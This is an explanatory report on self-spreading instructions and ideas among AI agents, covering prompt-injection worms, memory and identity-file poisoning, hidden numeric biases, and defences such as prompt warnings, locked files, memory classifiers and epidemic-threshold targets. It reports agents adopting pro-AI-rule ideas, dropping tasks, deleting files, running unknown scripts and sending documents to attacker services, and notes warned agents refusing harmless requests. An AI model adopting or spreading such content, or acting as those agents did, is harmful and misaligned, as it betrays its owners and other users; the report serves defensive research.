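# Defending networks of AI agents against self-spreading ideas: auditing agents, moderation and contagion monitors

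## How ideas and instructions pass from one AI agent to another

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps. It can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, read and change files, and often keep a memory from one task to the next. Companies and private users now run agents that hand work to one another, write code for the same project, or post on social networks built for agents. An agent network is a set of agents that can influence one another in these ways, whoever owns them. Agents in a network read what other agents write, and what they read can change what they do. This influence is usually intended, but it also lets an idea or an instruction spread from agent to agent if it includes a request to pass it on.

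### What an agent reads

A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next by itself. Its behavior at any moment is steered by its context, which is all the text the software gives it: standing instructions from whoever set up the agent (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, and the contents of every file, web page or message the agent has opened. The context is usually lost when the session ends.

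Agents therefore keep files. In OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, MEMORY.md holds long-term notes and SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, boundaries and tone. The program inserts both into the system prompt on the first turn of a new session, according to its documentation. SOUL.md is an example of an identity file, an editable file whose text goes into the system prompt at each start. Bau Lab's guide *OpenClaw AI Agents* stresses that the agent doesn't choose to read this text, which is "already there when it starts thinking". Another agent program, Hermes, works in much the same way. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, SOUL.md comes first in the system prompt. The agent writes its own MEMORY.md, which the program loads as a fixed snapshot when the next session starts, so what an agent writes in one session can steer it in the next.

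All of this reaches the model as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the system prompt and the user more weight than a web page, but no hard boundary separates an order from text that merely looks like one. Prompt injection exploits this. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, describe it as an attack in which a malicious instruction in an external document overrides the original request, so that the attacker takes on the authority of the model's owner. (A jailbreak, a related term, is a text or image that gets a model to do what its training should make it refuse.)

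### The three steps of a hop

In a hypothetical case, a museum runs an agent that answers requests to borrow objects. An agent at another museum writes to it about an ordinary loan. The message adds that several museum agents now close each letter with a line in praise of steam railways and invite whoever they write to next to do the same. The loans agent replies that it will join in, which means it has adopted the content.

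In the storage step, the loans agent writes a note about the custom in MEMORY.md or adds a line about it to SOUL.md. Without this step, the custom would vanish with the context at the end of the session. The next day the software loads the file, and the agent starts work with the custom among its standing instructions, perhaps with no record of where it came from. Microsoft (2026) describes this effect in a warning about "AI memory poisoning", in which the assistant later treats planted instructions as its user's legitimate preferences.

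That afternoon the loans agent writes to an insurer's agent, includes its line about steam railways and extends the invitation. This passes the content on, leaving the insurer's agent in the position the loans agent was in the day before. Each transfer of the content from an infected agent to a clean one is called a hop.

Now suppose the custom also included a rule that objects from a certain dealer need no check on their ownership history. Every agent that adopted the railway line would also adopt the rule, and a person skimming the letters might notice only that the agents seemed oddly fond of trains. A memetic trojan is content like this, which looks like ordinary communication, leads the agent that adopts it to pass it on, and may carry a further hidden behaviour. The railway custom would be a memetic trojan even without the rule about the dealer.

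Ideas that spread between agents could also arise without a designer. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Mind Viruses*, though they designed the content for their own experiments on spread. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* raises a related worry that an AI system that at first schemes only occasionally (pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate) could come to do so consistently through updates to its own long-term memory.

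A defence can act at any of the three steps. A filter or a warning may keep the loans agent from adopting the custom. Locking its files or checking new memory entries may keep the custom from outlasting the session. Checking outgoing letters may keep the custom from reaching the insurer. Each defence leaves a gap. Locking the files doesn't stop the custom from spreading if the loans agent writes to the insurer before its session ends, and checking outgoing letters leaves the loans agent with both the custom and its rider. The steps can also happen in a different order. For example, an email assistant that files every incoming message stores the content first and adopts it only when a later question brings the message up.

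Even without any defence, a message sometimes fails to spread because agents restate it in their own words. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, planted false statements in agents' memories, each with an added string of characters that made a memory search more likely to return it. They then had a model restate the planted item repeatedly, using each answer as the next input. The string gradually disappeared, and from the third restatement on, the search no longer favoured the planted item. The false answer itself faded more slowly. To survive being passed on many times, content therefore has to remain effective when paraphrased or push agents to copy it exactly. Demands to repeat a message word for word may help defenders detect such content, since they should be fairly rare in ordinary work.

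### The channels

A transmission channel is any route by which one agent's output affects another agent's behaviour. The six channels below differ mostly in who can see the content in transit.

- Direct messages. In the coding teams that Papadopoulos and colleagues built, agents had a tool for writing privately to one another. Nobody outside such an exchange sees the text unless the software logs it and someone reads the log.
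- Public posts. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had tens of thousands of them at its peak. A single post can reach any of its readers, and the site's operator can see it too.
- Shared workspaces. Agents on one project often work in the same folders, where each can open what another has left. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) lists a demonstration called AgentHopper, aimed at coding assistants, which used git repositories (the stores in which programmers keep successive versions of their code) both to persist and to spread.
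- Documents that people hand on. A PDF, an email or a web page brought the content into the network in the experiments of Lee and Tiwari. The agents at either end need no connection of their own, because a person who forwards a report supplies one.
- Shared memory. Some networks give several agents one store of notes to search, and a single planted entry can then reach all of them without any message passing between them. Where each agent has its own memory, as Men and colleagues expect in fields such as healthcare, the content has to get in agent by agent.
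- Wording that carries a bias no reader can see. Weckbecker and colleagues, whose work Papadopoulos and colleagues summarise, shifted agents' preferences for particular animals through innocuous discussions that contained specially selected tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A vendor's database entry, Promptfoo's *Thought Virus Network Infection*, describes an attack that spreads in a network without setting off monitors for malicious content between agents.

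Reading the messages may not catch hidden wording, because a person or a filter can examine the text and find nothing wrong with it.

### Origins in 2024

Research on this subject goes back to three 2024 papers, all of which used models that are now well out of date. In February Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents that could read images and chatted in random pairs. They put one doctored image into one agent's memory, and after 27 to 31 rounds nearly all the agents were infected and producing harmful output. In March Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, presented Morris II, which targeted email assistants that look up old messages and add them to the model's context (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). A planted email entered the assistant's store, came up in a later search, and led the assistant to write a reply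 containing private data. That reply infected the next assistant once it entered that assistant's store, as Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024) recounts. The test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, and in one configuration roughly one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the source of these figures, notes that the work shows feasibility and does not report a worm loose on public email systems. In October Lee and Tiwari showed that plain text passed between agents could also spread an infection. It reached everyone in a simulated town of 10 agents by turn 4.7, and in a town of 20 by turn 6.3, but only when the planted text also inflated the importance score that agents used to choose what to recall. Without that, the infection soon died out.

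Percentages from such studies are hard to compare because nobody can directly observe whether an agent is infected (has adopted the content and is disposed to pass it on), so studies use different measures. Gu and colleagues count an agent as infected only if it carries the image and behaves harmfully. Men and colleagues count wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so an agent that believes the falsehood but never repeats it still adds to the total. Papadopoulos and colleagues use a language model to score the agent's memory file from 0 to 3 at the end of a coding session, and they count only a 3 as an infection. In their other set-up, a chain of brief meetings between agents, they count an agent only if its files contain directives likely to make it spread the content when it next starts.

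### The names in use

"Memetic trojan" is a working term. *Modeling Creativity* (2014) describes a meme, a word Richard Dawkins introduced in 1976, as an idea that spreads from person to person within a culture. In computer security, a trojan is harmful software disguised as something harmless. Researchers also use several other names, which do not all mean the same thing.

Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier work by what does the copying. A memory system that stores incoming text word for word copies it automatically, without persuading the agent of anything. Some character strings cause a model to repeat them as soon as they enter its context; *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack* studies these as self-propagating input. In *Mind Viruses*, the agent is persuaded in open conversation and spreads the idea through its own messages. This difference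 matters for defence because a warning in an agent's prompt is meant to counter persuasion, and there is less reason to expect it to stop a memory system from storing a message.

Two other terms are broader or vaguer. "Promptware" is prompt injection viewed as malware that works in stages. In Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the paper, spread to other users and systems is only the sixth stage. "Agent worm" appears in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which covers propagation across agent platforms. The similarly named "AI-driven worm" in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) is a different subject, malware that uses a language model to work out how to break into each new computer.

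| Name | Where it appears | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| AI worm, self-replicating prompt | Cohen and colleagues | Text planted in email, which assistants store and repeat |
| Infectious jailbreak | Gu and colleagues | A doctored image held in agents' memories |
| Contagious jailbreak | Men and colleagues | A false statement with an added string that forces repetition |
| Prompt infection | Lee and Tiwari | An instruction that each agent hands to the next |
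| Self-propagating input | *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack* | A string that agents repeat to one another |
| Thought virus | Promptfoo | A bias that travels in the messages between agents |
| Promptware | *The Promptware Kill Chain* | Any staged prompt injection, whether or not it spreads |
| Agent worm | *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* | Attacks that move between agent platforms |
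| Mind virus | Papadopoulos and colleagues | An idea or goal that agents adopt and pass on |

### Five kinds of defence

- A prompt-level control is an instruction in the agent's own prompt, such as a warning against ideas that ask to be spread.
- Configuration protection bars an agent from changing the files that set its standing instructions.
- A moderation layer is a filter outside the agent that can block, label or hold back messages, posts or memory entries.
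- An auditing agent inspects or questions other agents for signs of infection.
- A contagion monitor follows content or behaviour across many agents and flags patterns of spread.

Some of these defenses already exist in partial form. Hermes, for instance, lets an owner require approval before the agent saves anything to its memory, according to Nous Research. The idea of a contagion monitor is about as old as the threat. The Morris II paper, quoted by MediaPost, proposed detecting worms by watching how agents interact with each other and with outside services such as mail servers. The owner of a single agent can add a warning or lock a file in an afternoon, but a monitor needs access to traffic among many agents, which may have many owners.

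## Experiments on spread, and what prompt warnings and protected files leave open

In experiments published in August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues bred content to spread between agents, and a one-paragraph warning in an agent's prompt stopped nearly all of it. The experiments also give the best available evidence on how much it matters that an agent can rewrite its own identity file. Both findings come from agents that talk to each other directly. Two other studies from 2026 looked at different channels, one at documents that people exchange and the other at numbers that carry a hidden bias. Prompt warnings and protected identity files have much less to act on in those channels.

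### A team of six coding agents

In the first of their two settings, Papadopoulos and colleagues put six agents on one software project. Each agent took subtasks from a common queue and could run commands, open files in a shared workspace, keep a private memory file and write to its teammates. One of the six started out infected, because its system prompt described an idea and told it to persuade the others. Unlike its teammates, this agent could use only private messages, so it could spread the idea only that way. Every agent ran for 30 turns.

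The researchers tested two kinds of mostly harmless idea, love of whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful kinds, the dominance of one country and the rule of AI systems over people. Since it is hard to guess what wording will spread, they had a language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite a pool of candidate prompts over several generations, and they kept the ones that spread best. The results therefore concern content that was selected for its ability to spread.

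The harmful ideas generally spread less easily than the harmless ones, and the model made a large difference. The idea that AI systems should rule took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Concern for AI welfare spread with every model except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents never wrote it into memory. The researchers attributed this exception to weak ability rather than resistance.

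Adopting an idea changed what the agents did. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted the whale idea, wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact marine researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. In another, Gemini 3 Flash agents dropped their coding tasks to work toward rule by AI systems. They wrote manifestos into shared files and set up scripts to keep the message in place. Truly harmful actions were rare. An agent sent a command to the network service of the machine it ran on in only one of 20 trials. Agents talked much more often about converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined, including in exchanges between agents that had started without the idea.

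Much of this spread was closer to broadcasting than to contagion, because the agent the researchers had infected did most of the spreading itself. When they let it reach only one teammate, which could then reach the rest, the idea got past that teammate in only a few trials.

### A chain of meetings

The second setting was designed to measure hops. Two agents met, took ten turns each and could exchange messages. The software then wiped their contexts and kept only their files. Each new agent started with an empty MEMORY.md and a SOUL.md containing OpenClaw's default text. Agents infected in one round met clean agents in the next.

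The share of clean agents infected in a round estimates *p*, the chance that a single meeting passes the content on. An infected agent that meets *m* others will infect about *m* × *p* of them, so the outbreak grows when *m* is larger than 1/*p*. If *p* is one half, for example, the outbreak grows when each infected agent meets more than two others.

Ideas often lost their meaning as they spread. Some content bred for the coding team survived ten hops in the chain while its ideology faded. In one case, a claim about the American technological order turned into a note about the importance of Linux machines. The infection rate did not fall as the message decayed, so an agent could pass on text that no longer carried the intended idea. Breeding the content again in the chain itself produced versions that kept their ideology over many hops, one way being to include instructions to copy at least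 part of the text exactly.

The researchers also bred content that asked agents to take one of five actions. Content requesting four of these spread with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: leaving a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, quietly altering a programming tool, deleting files from a user's home directory, and running an install script from an unknown source. For these four, the infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. Some agents read the install script and then declined to run it. Content asking agents to leak secrets never spread with Haiku despite several attempts, though it had some success with Gemini 3 Flash.

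Resistance to one kind of content did not guarantee resistance to another. In the coding team, GPT-5.4 had resisted the idea of rule by AI systems, but in the chain it was about as susceptible to the action content as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly until the researchers emptied its identity file, and then some infections got through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers wrote the content into its SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the agent it had been meant to infect. An owner can't infer an agent's safety from its model's capability or from a test with one harmful idea.

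Content can also become more infectious without anyone redesigning it. The researchers ran the four actions for 20 hops, erasing every file except SOUL.md between meetings. All four survived, some with changes, and some of the altered versions infected more agents in a single meeting than the originals did. The successful changes included a softer tone and a growing list of the agents that had carried the text. A defence tuned to the original wording might therefore become less effective over a long outbreak, although 20 hops in such a simple setting is weak evidence for this.

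### What the identity file adds

Among agents infected along the chain, 88% had the content in SOUL.md, and they infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The other 12% had saved it in another file, and they infected the next agent in only 17% of meetings.

Most of the gap came from the carrier, which was reminded to spread the content when it was in the identity file, SOUL.md. Agents with the content in another file often overlooked or dismissed the instruction to spread it when they next started, and 68% of their meetings failed for that kind of reason, compared with 23% for agents with the content in SOUL.md. If anything, the agents they met were slightly less likely to turn down the content when the carrier had it in an ordinary file (14% of meetings) than when the carrier had it in SOUL.md (22%).

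This is the main laboratory argument for configuration protection, but it's indirect because Papadopoulos and colleagues never locked the file. If a lock pushed all infections into other files and those infections still spread 17% of the time, an infected agent would need about six meetings instead of two to keep the outbreak going. That would be a real obstacle in a sparse network but a minor one in a busy network.

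The 17% figure may also be too low. The action content was bred for an editable SOUL.md, and content bred for a locked one would probably look different. Claude Haiku 4.5 was reluctant to rewrite its identity file, and the harmless ideologies bred on it spread in extra files instead, copied word for word. The software in the chain also loaded only SOUL.md into the system prompt, so an agent had to open MEMORY.md itself. OpenClaw loads both, so a note in memory could give an ordinary OpenClaw agent the same reminder that SOUL.md gave in the experiment. Agents that chose to save the content somewhere less prominent may have been less drawn to it to begin with, in which case their low success rate is weak evidence of what a lock would do.

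Agents with an empty identity file caught the content more often than those with OpenClaw's default text. Agents with coding tasks passed it on less, mostly because infected agents were distracted by their half-finished projects when they woke. A made-up personality did not by itself protect an agent. One agent that the researchers had told to talk like a pirate stayed in character while it ran the install script and saved the content.

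Telling agents that they were on a social network cut infections substantially, because they distrusted the messages more. The researchers then built a mock social network where the content had to travel through posts. Some posts infected their first reader, but that reader's own posts were too diluted to infect anyone else. The one partial success came from changing the install script to overwrite SOUL.md, the agent's identity file, directly. Gemini 3 Flash agents then passed the infection on over one hop about 60% of the time, and GPT-5.4 agents about 5%. The same content did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the agent does not have to decide to edit the file, a lock that only disables its editing tool would not stop this version. The lock would have to block changes by any program the agent runs.

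### The warning paragraph

The warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested is a short paragraph at the end of the default SOUL.md. It tells the agent that some agents carry self-spreading patterns of thought, and asks it to recognise these and help stop them. It also tells the agent to treat a request to do something and then pass it to the next agent as a sign of infection, and to refuse. A model wrote the paragraph in one attempt and nobody tuned it.

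With the paragraph in place, the four actions stopped spreading. In many meetings, the warned agent even persuaded the infected one to clean its own SOUL.md.

A defence may fail once the attacker knows about it, so the researchers evolved new content against warned agents, testing more than 150 candidates over 15 generations. The model that rewrote the candidates was given the full exchanges, including the warning. No candidate spread further than one hop, and most failed to convince even the first agent. In a few cases the warned agent carried out the action but refused to pass the content on. One candidate for the cryptocurrency advertisement was much vaguer about spreading and managed a single hop about 5% of the time.

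The researchers' explanation is that the content they could breed kept spreading only if it openly and prominently asked agents to pass it on, and that request made it match the warning's description. An attacker who hid the request to escape the warning would therefore have content that didn't spread for long.

That explanation is convincing for this kind of content, but the test was narrow. It covered only the four actions and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already harder to infect than Gemini 3 Flash. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their breeding method tends to produce blunt content, so it could have missed a subtler design. They also don't rule out a jailbreak that leads an agent to ignore its prompt. They expect small changes to the paragraph to defeat such attempts, which is plausible, but they haven't shown it.

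The warning was in SOUL.md, a file that the agent could edit, and Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to overwrite the whole file with a long piece of infected text, which would delete the warning. It would be safer to put the warning in a part of the system prompt that the agent cannot change, so prompt warnings and protected files should be used together.

Papadopoulos and colleagues regard the present threat as real but limited. They say their agents started with little to do, were connected to a stranger immediately and could talk for ten turns, which should make infection easier than in ordinary use. They concentrated on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly because these were easier to infect. However, the agents had few tools and little time, and the researchers did not use known jailbreaks, which may have made infection harder. They also note that an attacker often has simpler options.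 In a team that shares one machine, compromising a single agent already gives access to that machine, and on a public network it may be easier to flood the site with posts.

### What caution costs

A warning may also make an agent refuse things it should do. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both this effect and the protection warnings gave. They simulated a chemical research laboratory run by seven agents, including a manager and an agent in charge of the laboratory robot. Once the team had started on a normal research task, the researchers sent one of the other five agents a malicious instruction meant to make the robot mix chemicals that would explode. To succeed, the instruction generally had to pass from agent to agent until it reached one that could run the robot.

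They compared four defences, each applied to all seven agents:

- A passive instruction told the agent to beware of suspicious messages.
- An active instruction told it to work against their spread as well.
- A passive "vaccine" was a false memory, placed at the start of the agent's history, in which it had received a malicious request and refused.
- An active vaccine was a false memory in which it had refused and then alerted the others.

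None of the instructions or memories mentioned explosions. The researchers ran each defence, and an undefended team, 36 times with each of five OpenAI models, for 180 runs per condition.

Undefended teams avoided the explosion in 76.7% of runs. The passive vaccine raised this to 83.3%, the passive instruction to 87.2%, the active instruction to 87.8% and the active vaccine to 90%, which cut the number of explosions from 42 to 18. Results differed widely between models. Undefended teams using GPT-4o mini blew up the laboratory in half their runs. The passive vaccine made no difference for them, while the active vaccine raised their success rate to 86.1%. GPT-4 Turbo and the newer of two GPT-4o versions had no explosions with either kind of instruction.

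To test whether the defences made agents less cooperative, Peigné and colleagues sent odd but harmless requests to 30 agents, each with a history of seven messages. They repeated this for each model, with each defence and with none, for 5,400 trials in total. The defended agents tended to accept fewer of the requests, and with some models the safest agents were also the least cooperative. The researchers call this a potential trade-off, which seems right, because refusing a colleague's strange request is a drawback but doesn't show that the team would do its normal work any worse.

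These instructions gave much less protection than the warning in *Mind Viruses*. The models were older, all from 2024 or earlier, and the instructions were generic, whereas the later warning described exactly what to look for. The studies also measured different outcomes, since a single obedient agent could blow up the laboratory, while the content in the chain had to convince one agent after another.

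Papadopoulos and colleagues counted infections but did not run a comparable test of cooperation, so nobody knows how their warning paragraph affects it. The warning's simple test could easily flag legitimate requests to do something and pass it on. For example, an agent leading a project might ask its teammates to adopt a new way of naming files and to tell whoever takes over from them. An agent that took the warning literally would refuse, and possibly tell the others to refuse too.

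### Documents that people pass on

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) examined assistants that never talk to one another. Each belongs to one person, has a private memory and acts only when that person asks it to read, write or edit something. For example, one person asks their assistant to summarise a report and later to draft a handover note, then sends the note to a colleague, whose own assistant reads it.

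The researchers built 36 simulated settings of this kind. Half were workplaces (customer support, software engineering and healthcare operations), and half involved private life, such as running a home or planning social gatherings. Each had 3 to 12 people and lasted 10 to 20 time steps. The assistants ran in OpenClaw with its default memory file. One document in each setting contained malicious content with instructions for the assistant to remember a goal and carry it into future documents. The goals ranged from recording a false note about which soft drink the user prefers to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice. The researchers developed the content separately for each model on 12 other settings, then froze it before testing it with new people, tasks and goals.

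A language model judged each assistant's memory. It counted an assistant as infected with the goal if its memory contained the goal, and as fully infected if the memory also contained enough of the instructions to spread the goal further.

| Model | Assistants infected with the goal | Fully infected | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% |
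| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% |

The team also built three larger settings, each with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three malicious documents at the start. The content reached 60–80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, and Luna's longest chains were three to eight hops. These figures come from one run per setting, with three times as many starting points, so they aren't directly comparable with the 38%. Assistants infected in the first 15 steps infected an average of between 1.3 others (Luna) and 2.1 others (Kimi-K2.6). This average is the reproduction number, and an outbreak grows while it is above one. Each model's average is based on only 19 to 30 early infections.

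Assistants usually took up the goal after opening an infected document. Luna did so in 69% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in all of them. The content's spread was limited because clean assistants did not come across it often. One reason was that infected assistants left it out of many of the documents they wrote.

More harmful goals spread less, as they had in *Mind Viruses*. When the team used only goals that would damage security, the share of infected Luna assistants fell from 38% to 27%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it fell only from 98% to 91%.

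All these figures depend on an outside service run by the attacker. The malicious text told each assistant to send every document it wrote to that service, which added a fresh copy of the text and sent the document back. The assistant therefore had to remember only the goal and a short instruction, and the text did not degrade from hop to hop. The attacker also received the documents, and at least 96% of infected assistants sent one or more. The team argues that the assistant still does the copying, because it writes the goal and the instruction into its draft before it contacts the service. Even so, the service repairs most of the damage that paraphrasing would do, so the results don't show how well assistants would spread the full text unaided.

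Blocking the service would remove this mechanism. OpenClaw lets agents fetch pages from any public address by default, but an owner could restrict an agent to approved addresses or require confirmation before it sends a file somewhere new. The team proposes both measures but did not test them.

It did test a version that needs no service, on a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 of the settings. This version was much weaker and fully infected only 21% of assistants. 30% of runs reached a second hop, 12% a third and 5% a fourth. The copies that survived were mostly intact. Spread failed mainly because infected assistants left the content out of what they wrote, in about a third of documents at the first hop and about two thirds at the second and third. As with the forgetful carriers in the chain of meetings, content that an agent stored but didn't bring up did not spread. The team made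 only a modest effort to improve this version and treats its figures as a lower limit.

Cost was not much of a barrier for GPT-OSS-120B or Luna. For GPT-OSS-120B, finding a working text took 109 trial runs and $1.71 of model use. Luna needed 4,002 runs and about $199, not counting the cost of the model that directed the search. The team gave up on Grok 4.6, a stronger model, after 571 runs because of the expense. About a fifth of runs were reaching a second hop by then, so stopping early isn't evidence that Grok 4.6 is immune.

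The team tested only one defence, a check on what goes into memory. The team gave recorded memory lists to an off-the-shelf classifier and asked whether they showed signs of prompt injection. The classifier flagged all 104 lists infected with the main text and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it caught only one in five false beliefs that came without instructions. It also flagged all 24 lists to which the team had added legitimate instructions, such as a user's wish to confirm the total before every order. When the team asked instead whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, false alarms fell to 4 of 24, and the classifier still caught every list infected with the main text.

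These are good results for a check that takes so little computing, but the team ran the classifier on stored memories after the simulations had ended. It did not rerun the simulations with the classifier switched on, or evolve new content to get past it, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did with their warning. It also did not test whether a warning would have helped. There is some reason to think it would, since the malicious text openly asked to be copied into future documents.

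### A bias carried by numbers

A warning against ideas that come with a request to spread them relies on the agent recognising those ideas. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used a bias that the agents' messages never mention. Language models sometimes link a number to an unrelated concept, apparently as a by-product of training. A model told to love the number 613, for example, may become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

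The researchers arranged six agents in a line, all running Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They tested every three-digit number to find the ones most strongly linked to a given animal. Then they told the first agent to favour one of these numbers and to share its enthusiasm with the next agent. Each agent in turn wrote to the one after it. After the conversation, the researchers asked each agent 200 times for its favourite animal. They excluded the under 1% of conversations in which an agent mentioned the animal.

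Talking about any number shifted the answers, so the fair comparison is with conversations about random numbers. Averaged over the ten numbers chosen for lions, the first agent named the lion about 20 times as often as it did after a random number. The second agent named it 6.3 times as often, the third 5.0 times, and the last about twice. Across ten different animals, the best number for each still clearly affected the third agent in nearly every case. By the sixth agent, the effect was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

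The researchers also looked for harm. They picked numbers that made the first of three agents more or less accurate on a test of common misconceptions, then checked whether the difference reached the other agents. It did, but average accuracy differed by only 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. By comparison, an openly malicious prompt lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

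Weckbecker and colleagues argue that this kind of bias can escape both filters that look for malicious content and defences that paraphrase messages. That is reasonable, but they didn't test either defence. Although the bias was hidden, the agents talked openly about a favourite number, which a warned agent might well find strange. The link between number and animal also differs from model to model, so in a network of different models an agent could pick up the preference for 613 without the preference for lions. The researchers questioned each agent with the conversation still in its context, so they did not show that the bias would remain after the context was wiped. So far they have shown that a hidden preference can pass through several agents, which is far from a working attack on a real network.

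### Where the two controls stop

Even a perfect warning protects only the agents that have it. The owner of a coding team can add it to every agent, but people who exchange documents each have their own assistant and can't add the warning to anyone else's. A refusal also doesn't remove the document. In one of the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the first assistant to read a malicious document never took up the goal, but three others later read the same document and did. Those three and the assistants infected through them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. Clearing an infected assistant's memory doesn't remove the document either, so the next copy can infect it again.

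Locking files runs into a different problem, because memory is only useful if the agent can write to it. An agent seldom needs to change its identity file, SOUL.md, so the owner loses little by locking it. But the infected assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* kept the malicious goal in MEMORY.md, which would have stayed open even with SOUL.md locked. The goal persisted there with almost no loss over as many as 15 time steps.

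The table covers both controls for each of the six channels. Entries marked "measured" come from one of these experiments, while those marked "inferred" are judgements based on how the channel works, which an experiment could overturn.

| Channel | Warning in the prompt | Locked identity file | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | Measured: stopped the four actions in the chain of meetings (Papadopoulos and colleagues); instructions roughly halved explosions in the laboratory (Peigné and colleagues) | Inferred: slows spread, because the content has to live in files that remind the carrier less | Inferred: agents whose owners added no warning |
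| Public posts | Inferred: helps, as with messages | Inferred: blocks a script that rewrites the file, if the lock also holds against programs the agent runs | Inferred: agents with other owners, which read the same posts |
| Shared workspaces | Inferred: helps if the agent treats text in a file as warily as a message | Inferred: no effect on project files | Inferred: project files, which the team must be able to change |
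| Documents that people hand on | Inferred: may help, since the tested content asked openly to be copied | Inferred: little effect, because memory can hold the content | Measured: a document that one assistant resisted went on to infect others (*Share-Borne AI Virus*) |
| Shared memory | Inferred: may keep an agent from acting on an entry, but not the software from storing it | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: the memory itself, which must stay writable |
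| Wording with a hidden bias | Inferred: little effect, because the bias makes no visible request | Inferred: no effect within a conversation | Measured: a weakening bias crossed six agents (Weckbecker and colleagues) |

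## What epidemic models say a defence must achieve

A defence can end an outbreak without blocking every transmission. The content dies out if each infected agent infects fewer than one other agent on average. Epidemiologists have built models around this threshold since the early twentieth century, and the same arithmetic gives targets for filters and audits in an agent network. The targets are rough because agents differ from patients, mostly in ways that make an outbreak harder to stop.

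### The threshold

The susceptible-infected-recovered model divides a population into three groups. In an agent network, a susceptible agent hasn't adopted the content but could, and an infected agent has adopted it. A recovered agent no longer has the content and can't adopt it again, perhaps because its owner cleaned its files and added a warning.

Suppose each infected agent meets *c* others a day and infects each clean one with probability *p*. If a fraction *x* of the network is still clean, each infected agent causes *c* × *p* × *x* new infections a day. Suppose also that owners clean a fraction *g* of the infected agents each day. The number of infected agents then grows as long as *c* × *p* × *x* is larger than *g*.

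The ratio *c*/*g* is the number of agents that an infected agent meets while it is infectious. Call this number *k*. At the start of an outbreak almost every agent is clean, so *x* is close to one and each infected agent infects an average of

*R* = *k* × *p*

others. This is the reproduction number. Even with *R* above one, a single first infection may come to nothing by luck. Growth stops once enough agents have caught the content. If agents mix evenly and none catches it twice, an outbreak with an *R* of 1.7 eventually reaches about 69% of a large network, and one with an *R* of 5 reaches more than 99%.

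A defence that stops a fraction *f* of the transmissions that would otherwise succeed lowers *R* to *R* × (1 − *f*). The new value is below one only if *f* is larger than 1 − 1/*R*.

### A target for filters

The chain of meetings that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran gives a value for *p*. It is the average of the 55% infection rate for agents with the content in their identity file and the 17% rate for the others, weighted by their shares of 88% and 12%:

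*p* = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

If an infected agent meets ten others before someone cleans it, *R* is about 5, and a filter has to stop about 80% of transmissions. If only ordinary files could carry the content, *p* would be 0.17, *R* would be 1.7, and a filter would have to stop about 41%. This is an illustration, not a forecast of what locking the identity file would do, because the 17% comes from agents that could also write to that file.

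The target depends heavily on the number of meetings:

| Agents met while infectious (*k*) | *R* with *p* = 0.50 | Share a filter must stop | *R* with *p* = 0.17 | Share a filter must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 60% | 0.85 | none |
| 10 | 5 | 80% | 1.7 | 41% |
| 20 | 10 | 90% | 3.4 | 71% |
| 50 | 25 | 96% | 8.5 | 88% |

In these calculations, a transmission is a whole meeting, which may contain several messages. If an infected agent tries again after a filter blocks its first message, the filter has to catch both attempts. Assuming it catches each attempt independently, a filter must catch about 89% of messages to stop 80% of meetings with two attempts, and about 93% if there are three. A vendor's figure for the share of messages caught is therefore not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

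Defences can be combined, however. With *R* at 5, neither a filter that stops 60% of transmissions nor a warning that stops 55% is enough alone. If each misses transmissions independently of the other, the two together bring *R* down to 0.9. The same reasoning applies to a perfect warning that only some owners install. In an evenly mixed network with an *R* of 5, about 80% of agents need the warning to prevent a large outbreak, which also protects the remaining 20% from one.

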